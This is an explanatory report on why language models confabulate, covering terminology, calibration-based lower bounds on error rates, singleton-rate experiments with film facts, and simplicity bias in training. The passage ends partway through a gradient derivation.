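# Why language models confabulate: learning the wrong pattern from training data

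## Confabulation, patterns and the structure behind them

A language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, confabulates when it presents a plausible false statement as fact. This behaviour is more commonly called hallucination. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives two examples. In May 2025, the researchers asked DeepSeek-V3, a freely distributed Chinese model, for the birthday of the paper's first author, Adam Tauman Kalai, and told it to answer only if it knew. They asked three times, and it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. Kalai's birthday is in the autumn. They also asked three chatbots for the title of his doctoral dissertation. Each gave a different title, dated 2002 at Carnegie Mellon, 2005 at Harvard and 2007 at MIT, and none had the title or the year right.

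These answers are plausible. ChatGPT's "Boosting, Online Algorithms, and Other Topics in Machine Learning" is the sort of title that a dissertation in Kalai's field would have. Training had evidently taught the model a lot about what such titles look like, but not the real title. One explanation of confabulation, generalised from such cases, is that training teaches a model regularities in text that only partly match the facts or rules that produced the text. Other possible explanations are that there was no regularity to learn, that the text itself was false, or that the model had learned the fact but failed to produce it. Telling these explanations apart takes some knowledge of how developers build a language model.

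### How a language model is built

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For instance, a model may receive the name DEEPSEEK as the four tokens D, EEP, SEE and K. Given a sequence of tokens, the model computes a probability for each token that could come next. A program then picks one of the likelier tokens, adds it to the sequence, and runs the model again. The pick is partly random, which is why a model asked three times for the same person's birthday can give three different dates.

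In pretraining, the developer runs the model over a very large corpus of text and adjusts its internal numbers, the parameters, so as to make the text that actually came next more probable. The quantity that pretraining minimises is the cross-entropy loss. Kalai and colleagues write it as

L(p̂) = E[−log p̂(x)],

where x is a piece of text drawn from the training corpus, p̂(x) is the probability that the model gives it, and E is the average over such draws. A token to which the model gave probability 1 costs nothing. With natural logarithms, a probability of 1/2 costs about 0.7 and a probability of 1/100 about 4.6, and the costs of successive tokens add up to the cost of the passage. The product of pretraining is a base model, which continues text but does not yet behave like an assistant.

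If nothing in the corpus bears on a person's birthday, the best a model can do is spread its probability evenly over the calendar, which gives a loss of about 5.9 for the whole date (the natural logarithm of 365). Putting nearly all the probability on one date would give a higher loss on average. Learning to answer "I don't know" would also raise the loss, because wherever the corpus has a date after someone's name, the loss increases with any probability the model placed elsewhere. When a user asks for the birthday, the model draws one date from that even spread. The date will be wrong 364 times in 365, but it will have the same form as a date that appears in the corpus a thousand times.

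The loss compares the model's predictions only with text, not with the world. This is often harmless, because text that repeats a fact correctly also teaches the model that fact. Einstein's birthday appears many times in the corpus, so a model that predicts those passages well gets the date right. Kalai and colleagues note that large models seldom get such facts wrong.

Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. The developer trains it further on examples of good answers, or has people or another model judge its answers and adjusts it towards the ones they prefer. One aim is to reduce false statements, and post-training does reduce some, including common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. It also affects how readily a model abstains by answering "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage abstaining, since most of them give zero for both an abstention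 and a wrong answer.

A language model can give a false answer without malfunctioning. In *How Not to Talk about Chatbot Mistakes*, Pantsar and Fabry (2024) distinguish factual mistakes from hardware faults and programming bugs. They argue that factual mistakes are more likely to occur because the model did not learn the patterns needed for accurate answers, and that mistakes are bound to happen with content that fits poorly into more general patterns.

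### The word and its rivals

The term "confabulation" is borrowed from neurology and psychiatry, where it means a false memory that a patient reports in good faith, often with great confidence. It typically occurs after brain damage or in certain dementias. Patients with Korsakoff's syndrome, a memory disorder that often follows years of heavy drinking, are prone to confabulate when the proper answer to a question would be "I don't know". A chatbot is in roughly the same situation when it is asked for a stranger's birthday.

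Engineers in computer vision used "hallucination" for something desirable, the filling in of detail in a blurred image. Machine translation researchers then used it for output that had no basis in the source sentence. After ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, newspapers extended it to false statements by chatbots in general.

The case for saying "confabulation" instead of "hallucination" is that a hallucination is a perception without a stimulus, and a chatbot answering a question doesn't perceive anything. Benj Edwards, a technology journalist, proposed the change in 2023, noting that in confabulation the brain fills a gap in memory convincingly and with no intention to deceive. He saw similar gap-filling in ChatGPT. In a medical journal, Smith, Greaves and Panch (2023) argued in *Hallucination or Confabulation?* that a more precise metaphor than hallucination could help researchers and the public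 better understand these systems.

Hicks, Humphries and Slater (2024), in *ChatGPT is bullshit*, prefer a third word, "bullshit", which they take from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt. Frankfurt distinguishes a liar, who cares about the truth enough to hide it, from a bullshitter, who is indifferent to it. They call speech or text produced without concern for its truth "hard bullshit" if it involves an attempt to mislead people about that lack of concern, and "soft bullshit" if it doesn't. They hold that ChatGPT's output is at least soft bullshit, and that it is hard bullshit if one is willing to ascribe intentions to the system based on its design.

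This gets something right about the cross-entropy loss, which has no term for truth, but it is less useful for explaining errors. In Scientific American's *AI's Bullshitting Obscures Who's to Blame for Its Mistakes*, the same three philosophers add that ChatGPT is bullshitting even when its statements are true, so the word does not distinguish a correct answer about Einstein's birthday from a false one about Kalai's. They also see little reason to connect the outputs with any kind of internal representation. That is a claim about what a network contains after training. It does not follow from the form of the loss, but experiments can test it.

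Pantsar and Fabry think that all three metaphors fail. They object to "confabulation" because clinicians and philosophers use the word in several senses, and the most promising of these, the false memory of an event in one's own life, cannot apply to a system that has no such events to remember. *Does ChatGPT need a psychiatrist?* reaches the compatible conclusion that human and model confabulation are alike mainly in observable behaviour and differ in mechanism. These objections seem right, but the word is still usable as a label for a kind of output, provided that nobody infers from it how the output came about.

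### A narrow sense and a wide one

Some researchers build a cause into the definition of confabulation. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, published in *Nature*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) reserve the term for claims that are both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that the answer changes with irrelevant details such as the random seed, the number that fixes the element of chance in picking tokens. In their example, a model is asked about the target of the drug sotorasib. It sometimes answers KRAS G12C, which is right, and sometimes KRAS G12D, which is wrong, though the instructions are identical. In a companion blog post with the same title (OATML, 2024), their Oxford research group describes such a model as making something up for "no reason". *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models*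 uses the term the same way.

Farquhar and colleagues exclude from their definition of confabulation errors that a model repeats because its training data were wrong, false statements made in pursuit of a reward, and systematic failures of reasoning or generalisation. Under this definition, a model that consistently followed a wrong pattern would not be confabulating, so the idea that wrong patterns cause confabulation would be false by definition.

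The restriction suits their purpose, which is to detect errors by asking the same question several times and measuring how far the answers diverge in meaning. But it doesn't separate errors by cause as cleanly as it seems to. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 ten times how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK, and it answered 2 or 3, though there is only one. They propose a systematic cause for these varying answers, which is that the model is a poor fit for the task, partly because it receives tokens and not letters. A related model, DeepSeek-R1, spells the word out step by step and counts reliably. So an error can be arbitrary in its details and still come from a fixed defect in what the model learned.

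The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) uses the word more broadly. According to a law firm's summary, Davis Wright Tremaine's *Latest NIST Guidance Identifies Generative AI Risks and Corresponding Mitigation Strategies* (2024), NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024) applies it to any case in which a system generates false content and presents it with confidence. "Confabulation" is used in that broad sense here, to mean a plausible false statement that a model presents as fact, whether or not it would produce the same statement on a second attempt.

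The definition of "hallucination" is no more settled. *Large Language Models Hallucination* (Alansari and Luqman, 2025), a survey of the field, applies the term to fluent content that is factually inaccurate or unsupported by external evidence. Its category of extrinsic hallucination includes any addition that is absent from the source material, even a true one. Kalai and colleagues mention another common definition, output not grounded in the training data, which would exclude a myth copied faithfully from the web. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) tries to unify the definitions by treating hallucination as inaccurate internal world modelling that is observable to the user, and calls for every test to state which reference world it assumes. This report adopts that requirement and uses the real world as its reference, except where experimenters have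 built an artificial one.

### Pattern and underlying structure

A pattern is any regularity in the training text that helps to predict it, whether or not it holds in the world. The underlying structure is whatever in the world produced the text, such as a set of facts or a rule. Planetary motion illustrates the difference. Early in the seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler found that each planet moves on an ellipse with the Sun at one focus, and that the square of its period is proportional to the cube of its mean distance from the Sun. Isaac Newton later derived these regularities from a force that weakens with the square of the distance. Both accounts give almost the same position for Mars next month, but only Newton's includes the force that explains its motion.

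The difference between learning a pattern and learning the structure behind it shows when conditions change. With the period T in years and the distance a in multiples of the Earth's distance from the Sun, Kepler's rule for the planets is T² = a³. Newton's theory gives, to a close approximation, T² = a³/M, where M is the mass of the central body in units of the Sun's mass. For the planets M is 1, so a learner trained only on planetary positions could leave it out and lose almost no accuracy, however much data it had. Io, a moon of Jupiter, orbits at about 0.0028 of the Earth–Sun distance, and the planets' rule gives it a period of about 1.3 hours. Its actual period is about 42 hours, because Jupiter has only a thousandth of the Sun's mass. A learner that had learned only the pattern would give its wrong figure for Io in exactly the same form as its correct figures for Mars.

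*From Kepler to Newton* (2026) draws the same contrast for neural networks, between predicting what happens next and capturing why it happens. It describes an earlier experiment in which a network predicted orbits very accurately without forming an internal representation of gravitational force.

*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) tests which account a learner has adopted by observing how it extrapolates from a small amount of information. This reveals the learner's inductive bias, which is the kind of rule it tends to adopt when the data allow several. Every learner that goes beyond its data has one. For example, the sequence 2, 4, 8 may continue with 16, if each number doubles the last, or with 14, if the steps between them are 2, 4 and 6. Both rules fit the data, so the learner's bias determines which one it adopts. A learner biased towards Newton's account would have something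 like a world model, an internal description of the state of things and how it changes, which could be used to answer questions about forces and moons as well as positions.

A language model can get the world wrong for two reasons. Its training text may be inaccurate or incomplete, and the model may fit that text with a rule that did not produce it. Fuller and cleaner text reduces the first problem but may not reduce the second, which can persist even when every sentence in the corpus is true. For example, T² = a³ holds for every planet but fails for moons, so more text about planets would not correct a model that had learned it as a general rule, but text about moons could.

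### Four sources of error

Kalai and colleagues list several statistical causes of error, including facts with no pattern behind them, models that fit the task poorly, prompts unlike the training text, and falsehoods in the training text. The division into four sources used here is similar. It combines poor fit and unfamiliar prompts, since in both the model follows a rule that does not suit the case, and it adds failures of recall.

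Sometimes there is no pattern to learn. Kalai's birthday is an arbitrary fact that can't be inferred from anything else about him, so a model can learn it only from text that states it. The model has still learned that questions about birthdays are answered with dates, so its false answer takes the form of a date. That regularity could also be called a wrong pattern, but the case belongs under "no pattern" because no better rule would have supplied the correct date, although one might have led the model to abstain.

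A model can also learn the wrong pattern where a right one was there to learn. Kalai and colleagues mention the question whether a pound of feathers or a pound of lead is heavier. Lead is the heavy one in almost any ordinary sentence, and a model that goes by the association will answer "lead". A pattern of this kind, which predicts well on the training data but does not hold where people later use the model, is a spurious correlation, or shortcut. (They offer the question as one that may trip certain models, without measurements, and file it under unfamiliar prompts.)

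A model sometimes makes a false statement because it copies false text from its training data. For example, many books and web pages contain the claim that people use only a tenth of their brains. A model that repeats this claim has predicted its training text well, and in that respect pretraining has worked as designed.

The remaining source of confabulation is failure to retrieve a fact the model has learned. Kalai and colleagues list the "reversal curse" among the causes that earlier researchers have proposed. A model trained on a fact in one direction may fail on it in the other. For example, it might name an actor's mother correctly but be unable to name the actor when given the mother's name. The model may have the fact and fail to retrieve it, or training may have stored only a one-way association, which would make this a case of learning the wrong pattern. The answers about sotorasib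 are similarly ambiguous. They are correct on some attempts, which could happen if the model holds the fact weakly or if it is guessing between two plausible names.

A single false answer rarely shows which source produced it, and the available kinds of evidence differ in what they can establish. Theoretical proofs can show that a given type of learner must make certain errors, chiefly where there is no pattern, but they rest on assumptions that real text only partly meets. Researchers who write the training data themselves can in principle separate all four sources, because they know the rule and every false sentence, but their results may not carry over to commercial models. Tests of finished models can show that errors follow a pattern, though outsiders can seldom check whether the training text contained it. The most direct way to tell whether a model lacks a fact or holds it without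 producing it is to examine the inside of the network. Studies of grading and reward address why a model answers when it could abstain, whatever the source of the error. Records of models in use show how often false statements occur and what their consequences are, but are usually little help in finding the cause.

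## Theory: guessing at facts that follow no pattern

A model trained only on true sentences can still produce false ones, and for some kinds of fact there is a proof that it must. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2024) illustrates the problem with a sentence saying that Alexa Wilkins had a tuna sandwich at Salumeria last Tuesday because of its good reviews. A phone's predictive keyboard should rate both "sandwich" and "salad" as likely after "tuna". If it wrote new sentences like the one about Wilkins, most would describe lunches that nobody ate. Facts about lunches, like Kalai's birthday, are arbitrary.

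Kalai and Vempala contrast arbitrary facts with systematic ones, such as 572 < 120523, which a learner can get right by learning the rule behind the examples. Their main result is that a model whose probabilities match the frequencies in text must state falsehoods about arbitrary facts at a rate close to the share of training facts that appear exactly once. In their 2025 paper, Kalai and colleagues derive a similar result from a more general inequality, which also covers prompts, answers of "I don't know" and other kinds of errors. The later version is easier to follow because it begins with a simpler task than writing.

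### Generating and classifying

This analysis covers only plausible strings, each of which is either valid or an error. V is the set of valid strings, E is the set of errors, and |V| and |E| are the numbers of strings in each. The training text follows a probability distribution p, which gives probability only to valid strings. The model has learned its own distribution p̂, and its error rate, err, is the total probability that p̂ gives to strings in E.

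The simpler task is to answer the question "Is it valid?" for a given string. Half the test strings come from the training distribution, and the other half are errors picked from E with equal probability. Any language model can be used to classify the strings, because it assigns a probability to each one. A string is classified as valid if its probability is above 1/|E|, and as an error otherwise. The misclassification rate, err_iiv, is the share of test strings that this rule classifies incorrectly.

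Kalai and colleagues prove that

err ≥ 2·err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ.

The term |V|/|E| is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than right. The term δ measures how far the model's confidence departs from the training text. If A is the set of strings above the threshold, then δ = |p̂(A) − p(A)|, the gap between the probability the model gives A and A's share of the training text. Because probabilities sum to 1, the gap is the same for B, the set of strings at or below the threshold.

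The proof treats the classifier's two kinds of mistake separately. One is accepting an error as valid. Each error appears in the test with probability 1/(2|E|), since errors make up half the test and are all equally likely. But the classifier accepts a string only if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|. Each accepted error therefore adds at least twice as much to the model's error rate as to the misclassification rate.

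The other mistake is to reject a valid string. Valid strings make up half the test, in the same proportions as in the training text, so twice the rate of this mistake is p(B), the share of the training text that falls in B. The model puts at least p(B) − δ of its probability on B. B contains at most |V| valid strings, each with probability at most 1/|E|, so they account for at most |V|/|E| of this. The rest, at least p(B) − |V|/|E| − δ, goes to errors. Adding the two parts gives the bound.

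For example, suppose the plausible strings are 365 sentences, each giving a different birthday for the same stranger. One is true and 364 are false. A model with no information gives each sentence a probability of 1/365, just under the threshold of 1/364. Its classifier therefore rejects every sentence, including the true one, and gets half the test wrong. No string lies above the threshold, so δ is zero and the inequality gives a lower bound on the error rate of 1 − 1/364, or 99.7%. The model's actual error rate is 364/365, which is also 99.7%.

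A model that always answers "I don't know" makes no errors. The bound allows this because the model predicts its training text badly, which makes δ large. Suppose the training text gives the stranger's birthday nine times in ten and says "I don't know" the tenth time. The model puts all its probability on a string that makes up a tenth of the text, so δ is 0.9 and the bound falls below zero.

### Why pretraining keeps δ small

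A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days for which she predicts a 30% chance of rain. The condition δ = 0 is a weak version of this. It requires only that the strings the model rates as likely, taken together, be as common in the training text as the model's probabilities imply. A model can meet this condition without having learned any of the facts, as in the earlier example where it gave all 365 dates equal probability.

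Kalai and colleagues give a short argument that minimising the cross-entropy loss tends to make δ small. Take a trained model, multiply the probability of every string in A by a number s, and rescale everything so that the total is 1 again. The loss changes by

log(1 + (s − 1)·p̂(A)) − p(A)·log s.

The slope of this expression at s = 1 is p̂(A) − p(A), and its absolute value is δ. If δ is not zero, a small change to s in one direction lowers the loss, so training had not reached a minimum. An overconfident model could reduce its loss just by lowering its probabilities for the strings it favours.

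This argument assumes that the model is flexible enough to make such an adjustment, at least approximately. Large networks probably are, and OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions provide some direct evidence. The base model was well calibrated, though calibration got worse after reinforcement learning, a form of post-training that adjusts a model by reward. But those measurements concern the choice between options A, B, C and D. As Kalai and Vempala point out, this differs from calibration over the statements that a model generates freely, which is what the theorems need. That kind of calibration is hard to measure because any one fact can be worded in so many ways.

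The bound comes from fitting the distribution of text, so it doesn't depend on language models producing one token at a time. The probability of a document is the product of the probabilities of its successive tokens, each given the tokens before it, so any distribution over documents can also be written as a token-by-token predictor. People sometimes blame token-by-token writing for confabulation because a model can start a sentence that it can't finish both truthfully and naturally, such as "Adam Kalai was born on" when it lacks the date. Computational limits might make token-by-token writing harmful in practice, but the bound holds with or without them.

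### The singleton rate

To get a number from the inequality, we need to know how badly the model must do at classification, which we can work out for arbitrary facts. Kalai and colleagues assume that each question has a fixed set of possible answers, and that the right one is picked at random, with equal probabilities and independently of all other questions. The training text contains N examples, each with a question and either the right answer or "I don't know". Each answer can be written in only one way.

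The model's output can't depend on the right answers to questions that the training text never answers, so the proof can treat those answers as if they were chosen at random after training. The classifier then does no better on average than a coin toss for an unseen person, whichever dates it accepts. Twice its misclassification rate is therefore at least about the probability that the next example drawn from the same source answers a question that the training text did not.

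That probability is called the missing mass. Alan Turing found a way to estimate it, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953. The estimate is the share of the sample made up of items that appear exactly once. If we set aside one of the N examples, it is new relative to the rest exactly when nothing else in the sample matches it, so the share of one-off items approximates the chance that a further draw will be new. Kalai and colleagues ignore answers of "I don't know" and call their version the singleton rate, sr, which is the number of questions that appear with an answer exactly once, divided by N.

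With probability at least 99% over the choice of answers and examples, any learning algorithm then produces a model with

err ≥ sr − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ,

where |E| now means the smallest number of wrong answers to any one question. For birthdays that number is 364. Suppose the singleton rate is 20%, the figure that Kalai and colleagues use as an illustration. The term 2/364 takes off about half a percentage point. With N = 10⁸ examples, the next term is about 0.015, which leaves an error rate of at least 18% minus δ. With N = 10⁶ it is about 0.118, and the bound drops to about 8% minus δ. With 100,000 examples it exceeds the singleton rate, and the bound gives no information.

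The term reflects sampling error and the cautious inequalities that the proof uses to control it, so it does not mean that models trained on smaller corpora make fewer errors. Kalai and colleagues also give an upper bound on the error rate of a simple calibrated learner. This learner memorises every answer it has seen. For other questions, it abstains as often as the training text does and otherwise guesses evenly among the possible answers. When the singleton rate is 20%, its error rate is at most about 20% with 10⁸ examples and 21% with 10⁶. A good calibrated learner therefore has an error rate of about 20% at either size, but the theorem guarantees most of that error rate only with 10⁸ examples.

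The memorising learner needs to see a birthday only once, so it gets the singletons right and makes errors only on people whose birthdays the corpus never gives. The singleton rate indicates how often new text from the same source would mention those people's birthdays. It is a share of examples rather than of people. If 100 training examples consist of 80 mentions of Einstein's birthday and one mention each of 20 other people's birthdays, the singleton rate is 20%, although 20 of the 21 people are singletons.

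Kalai and Vempala argue that many facts can appear only once even in a corpus as large as the web, because developers deliberately remove duplicates from training data. They add that in many natural distributions, a roughly constant share of items occurs once, however large the sample grows. They think the most likely examples are unremarkable details in places such as the notes of public meetings.

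The 2024 theorem has the same leading term but different assumptions. It assumes no prompts, no abstentions, and at most one arbitrary fact per document. It also assumes that all possible statements missing from the training text are about equally likely to be true, though a weaker version relaxes this. Falsehoods must far outnumber facts, because to hold with 99% probability the theorem subtracts 300 times the ratio of facts to possible falsehoods. The subtraction is negligible for invented lunches or article titles, which have astronomically many false combinations. For birthdays it is 300/364, or 82%, which would more than cancel a singleton rate of 20%. The 2025 theorem subtracts only 2/364 for birthdays, so it can handle questions with a few hundred possible answers.

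### A test with film facts

In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, Miao and Kearns (2025) tested the relation in models small enough to train by the thousand. They took facts from the film database IMDb, each listing an actor, co-star, film, director, genre and year. They copied each fact a random number of times, using a Pareto distribution, in which a few items get very many copies and most get few. Changing the shape of this distribution changed the singleton rate, which they call the monofact rate. They then drew 10,000 statements, trained a model on them, and had it generate 10,000 more. Any generated statement not in the full set of true facts counted as a hallucination.

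The models were bigram models, which generate each entry based only on the one before it. As the monofact rate rose from 0% to 100%, the hallucination rate rose roughly in a straight line from about 0% to about 50%. The slope was therefore about one half, whereas the monofact rate has a coefficient of 1 in the theorem.

The two figures are compatible because the theorem also subtracts miscalibration, which Miao and Kearns found to rise along with the monofact rate. If every fact appears once and only half the output is false, the bound implies a miscalibration of at least about 0.4. This is plausible for a bigram model because, when entries seldom recur, each has only one or two possible successors. The model therefore often reproduces whole training statements, whereas a fresh sample of film facts would contain many new ones. But Miao and Kearns do not derive the slope, and they report that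 such coefficients vary widely with the type of model, its capacity and the data. There is therefore no reason to expect a slope of one half for other models or other facts.

It is also unclear how many of these errors come from facts that follow no pattern. A bigram model that has just produced a director's name has no record of which film it was describing, so it can attach the genre of one of the director's films to another. According to Miao and Kearns, models that look further back memorise better and hallucinate less, though the relation between the three quantities persists. Part of the error at any given monofact rate must therefore come from how little context the bigram model uses. The experiment is good evidence that rare facts and false statements are correlated, but weaker evidence about the cause.

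Miao and Kearns then deliberately changed the miscalibration while holding the monofact rate fixed. After training a bigram model, they picked some of the training statements and counted each one an extra time, which made the model overconfident about them. In runs with 5,000 training statements, repeating 312 of them (about 6%) sharply raised miscalibration and in some cases cut hallucinations by about half. The reductions were largest where the monofact rate was high. The effect disappeared as the repeated portion approached the whole corpus, because doubling every count leaves the probabilities unchanged.

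They obtained a similar effect in transformers, the type of language model used in current chatbots, by repeating examples during further training on short biographies. Hallucinations fell by up to 40% with no loss of accuracy, and the reduction was statistically significant in six of eight configurations. This fits the theory, which allows a model to make fewer errors at the same singleton rate if it is less well calibrated. Repetition worsens calibration by shifting probability towards statements in the training data.

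In an earlier version of the study, Miao and Kearns used Google's Gemini without training it. They put invented statements into the prompt and had the model produce more of the same kind. Errors rose consistently as the monofact rate went from 10% to 90%. When they set the repetitions by a bell-shaped distribution instead, they could vary the rate only between 70% and 90%, and they found no relation within that range. The published paper lists its reviewers as A.K. of OpenAI and S.S.V. of Georgia Tech, presumably Kalai and Vempala, so a replication by people less connected to the theorem would be useful.

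### Errors the arbitrary-facts theorem does not require

The singleton rate explains errors only where the training text leaves the answer open, so it doesn't cover facts that appear several times. Kalai and Vempala give the example of references to books and articles, which chatbots have often invented. Authors and institutions want their publications noticed, so even a paper that nobody cites tends to appear on a CV, a university page and several indexes. Few publications should then be missing from a large corpus, and there would be no statistical reason for a calibrated model to make up titles. Kalai and Vempala suggest limited capacity as one alternative cause, since a model's parameters have to store much more than titles.

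The same reasoning applies to the false titles that three chatbots gave for Kalai's dissertation. Because he is a working researcher, the real title probably appears on several pages of the training corpus. If so, the theorem does not explain the false titles, though it may well explain the false birthdays given for him, and these similar errors could have different causes.

Arithmetic is also outside the theorem. Sums follow rules that a learner could in principle extract from examples, so a wrong sum needs another explanation. The theorem can apply to some facts of a given kind and not to others. Kalai and Vempala note that some people eat the same lunch in the same place every day, and a model that learned their habits would make fewer false statements about lunches. They also see no clear statistical reason for errors about a document the user supplied, because a system could check its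 summary against the text and discard the mistakes.

The theory also leaves open which wrong answer a model gives. In the 2025 setting all wrong dates are equivalent, and the memorising learner chooses among them with equal probability, but real models may not. One of DeepSeek-V3's three guesses at Kalai's birthday was 1 January, a date that many forms and databases use as a default. Three answers are far too few to show a preference, but a model could favour some dates, or infer a likely one from a person's name or nationality, and still satisfy the bound. Predicting the content of a false answer requires knowing what patterns the model has learned, which the singleton rate does not measure.

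### When a rule exists and the model misses it

The general inequality holds whatever the reason for the misclassification, so it covers more than arbitrary facts. Kalai and colleagues also apply it to what they call poor models. A model can be poor because no model in its family can represent the right rule, just as no straight line can separate the inside of a circle from the outside. It can also be poor because training produced a worse model even though the family contains a good one.

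Their example of a model family that can't represent the rule is the trigram model, which predicts each word from the two before it and was the standard kind of language model in the 1980s and 1990s. The prompts "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of" should continue with "her mind" and "his mind" respectively. A trigram model receives only the last two words, "out of", so it gives "her" the same probability q after both prompts. If "her" and "his" are the only options, it errs with probability 1 − q on the first prompt and q on the second, which averages to one half for every q.

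Kalai and colleagues obtain the same figure from a theorem for multiple-choice questions with one right answer. Let C be the smallest number of choices, and let opt be the lowest misclassification rate that any model in the family can reach, with the best choice of threshold. Then

err ≥ 2(1 − 1/C)·opt.

Here C is 2 and opt is 1/2, so the error rate is at least 1/2. The inequality has no δ term, so a trigram model can't avoid the errors by being miscalibrated. More text would not help, but a wider window would. The amount of text an n-gram model needs grows exponentially with the width of its window, which is one reason the problem was hard to fix with n-gram models.

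Unlike the birthdays, this case has a pattern to learn. The pronoun at the start of the sentence determines the one at the end, and the training text contains many examples of this. Kalai and colleagues put models' miscounting of the Ds in DEEPSEEK in the same class.

The proof is less informative when a model family contains the right rule but training settles on another. The inequality still holds, so the model's error rate is at least twice the rate at which its probabilities fail to separate valid strings from errors, up to the two correction terms. This relates the two kinds of failure but doesn't explain why either occurs. Explaining why training would prefer a spurious correlation to a rule the model could have represented would require assumptions about inductive bias, which the theorem doesn't make.

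Kalai and colleagues add a case in which a rule exists but no practical learner can find it. Suppose the prompts ask the model to decrypt messages in a secure code, and the training text contains correct decryptions. The message and a secret key fully determine each answer. Without the key, however, no efficient program can tell a true decryption from a random one much better than chance, so to the model the answers are like arbitrary facts. A calibrated model must therefore answer almost every such prompt wrongly unless it abstains.

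All their results assume that the training text is true. They expect error rates higher than the bounds when the text contains errors, as real corpora do, and when users' prompts differ from those in the training text.

### Whether errors are inevitable

Kalai and Vempala's argument that language models must hallucinate applies only to calibrated models, and they state explicitly that it does not make hallucination inevitable. Kalai and colleagues give the counterexample of a system that combines a database of questions and answers with a calculator and replies "I don't know" to everything that neither can handle. It can give the chemical symbol for gold and the sum of 3 and 8, and it never states a falsehood, but it is badly calibrated as a model of text. In a December 2025 talk on the work of Kalai and colleagues, Vempala said that post-training could in principle bring the error rate down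 to zero.

Ziwei Xu, Sanjay Jain and Mohan Kankanhalli argue the opposite in *Hallucination is Inevitable* (2024). They assume that a computable function gives the right answer to every possible question, and that a model hallucinates if its output differs from this function anywhere. Given any list of computable models, they can construct a truth function that contradicts every model by going down the list and choosing an answer that differs from each model's. The proof is sound under these assumptions, but its definition of hallucination is much wider than the usual one. It counts "I don't know" as a failure wherever an answer exists, so the database with its calculator hallucinates on nearly everything. The result also doesn't imply that errors are frequent, since a single wrong answer is enough to count as hallucination.

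Another line of theory concerns breadth, meaning how much of the valid text a model can produce. In *Language Generation in the Limit* (2024), Jon Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan assume a learner that receives valid strings from an unknown language, one after another. Its only other information is that the language is on some infinite list of candidates, and it never receives an invalid string. They prove that this learner can always reach a point after which everything it generates is new and valid. Their method may achieve this by producing only a narrow part of the language. In *On the Limits of Language Generation* (2025), Alkis Kalavasis, Anay Mehrotra and Grigoris Velegkas also require breadth, and show that for many lists of candidates a large class of learners can't achieve both validity and breadth.

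Kalai and colleagues read these two papers as showing an inherent trade-off. For broad classes of languages, a model that generalises beyond its training text will either produce invalid strings or fail to produce the full range of valid ones. Their own counterexample illustrates this trade-off because it avoids errors by answering very little. The breadth and calibration results rest on different assumptions, but under both, a model avoids errors by leaving out some valid text. The breadth results concern which strings a model can produce, and the calibration results concern how much probability it gives them.

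This tradeoff may be quite acceptable for a chatbot. A chatbot doesn't need to reproduce the distribution of birthdays in the corpus, and a user who asks about a stranger is better off with an abstention than with a random date. With a singleton rate of 20%, a post-trained model could answer about 80% of the birthday questions that the training text would answer, and abstain on the rest, without error. The usual way of grading models would discourage these abstentions. The model would also have to distinguish the people whose birthdays it has learned from everyone else, and the theorems do not establish whether a trained network can do that.

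## Theory: which pattern training picks when several fit

Birthdays are hard to predict because no rule determines them, whereas most other text is hard to predict because several rules fit it. For example, planetary positions fit both Kepler's T² = a³ and Newton's law. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call such a problem underspecified. The same training procedure can produce many models that do equally well on held-out data from the same source but behave differently when conditions change.

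Held-out data can't reveal the difference, because they contain the same coincidences as the training data. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes shortcuts as rules that pass the standard test but fail under harder conditions. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a network that sorts photographs into water birds and land birds. Most of the water birds are on water, so the network can score well by using the background, but it will then misclassify a duck on a lawn.

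Every learner needs some bias to choose between such rules. Suppose a yes-or-no question has eight possible inputs and the training data give the answers for five. There are eight ways to fill in the other three, all consistent with the data. If the eight are equally likely, any learner gets half of the unseen answers right on average. This is the idea behind the no-free-lunch theorems, under which no single algorithm can solve all problems well without strong assumptions.

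Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, reply that real problems are a very unusual selection from all possible ones. Fewer than one bit string in a thousand can be produced by a program more than ten bits shorter than the string itself, because there are far fewer programs that short than there are strings. But real data usually have a lot of structure and compress well, so a bias towards simple rules suits them.

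"Simple" has to mean simple for the learner, though. Transformers struggle to learn whether a string of 0s and 1s contains an even number of 1s, even though the rule fits in one line. *Noise Stability of Transformer Models* (2026) reviews evidence that transformers favour functions whose output seldom changes when a single token changes, whereas changing any digit in this task reverses the answer. An underlying rule can therefore be short to state, as many physical laws are, and still be harder to learn than a cruder pattern.

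### How one feature crowds out another

Researchers call the tendency of networks to learn simple functions "simplicity bias". Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, trained networks on data where one simple feature and several complex ones each predicted the label perfectly. The networks still classified test data perfectly when the complex features were scrambled, but did no better than chance when the simple one was scrambled. The result held across several architectures and training methods. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, rigorously defined the bias and established it for networks with one hidden layer.

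Part of the explanation lies in the gradient, the slope of the loss with respect to each parameter, which determines how far training moves that parameter. Take a task with two labels, y = +1 and y = −1, and two features that always agree with the label. Feature 1 has the value 3y and feature 2 the value y, so feature 1 gives a stronger signal. The model computes a score f = 3y·w₁ + y·w₂ and minimises the logistic loss, log(1 + e^(−yf)), which is the cross-entropy loss for two options. Let q = 1/(1 + e^(yf)) be the probability that the model gives to the wrong label. Gradient descent with very small steps then changes the weights at the rates

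dw₁/dt = 3q and dw₂/dt = q.

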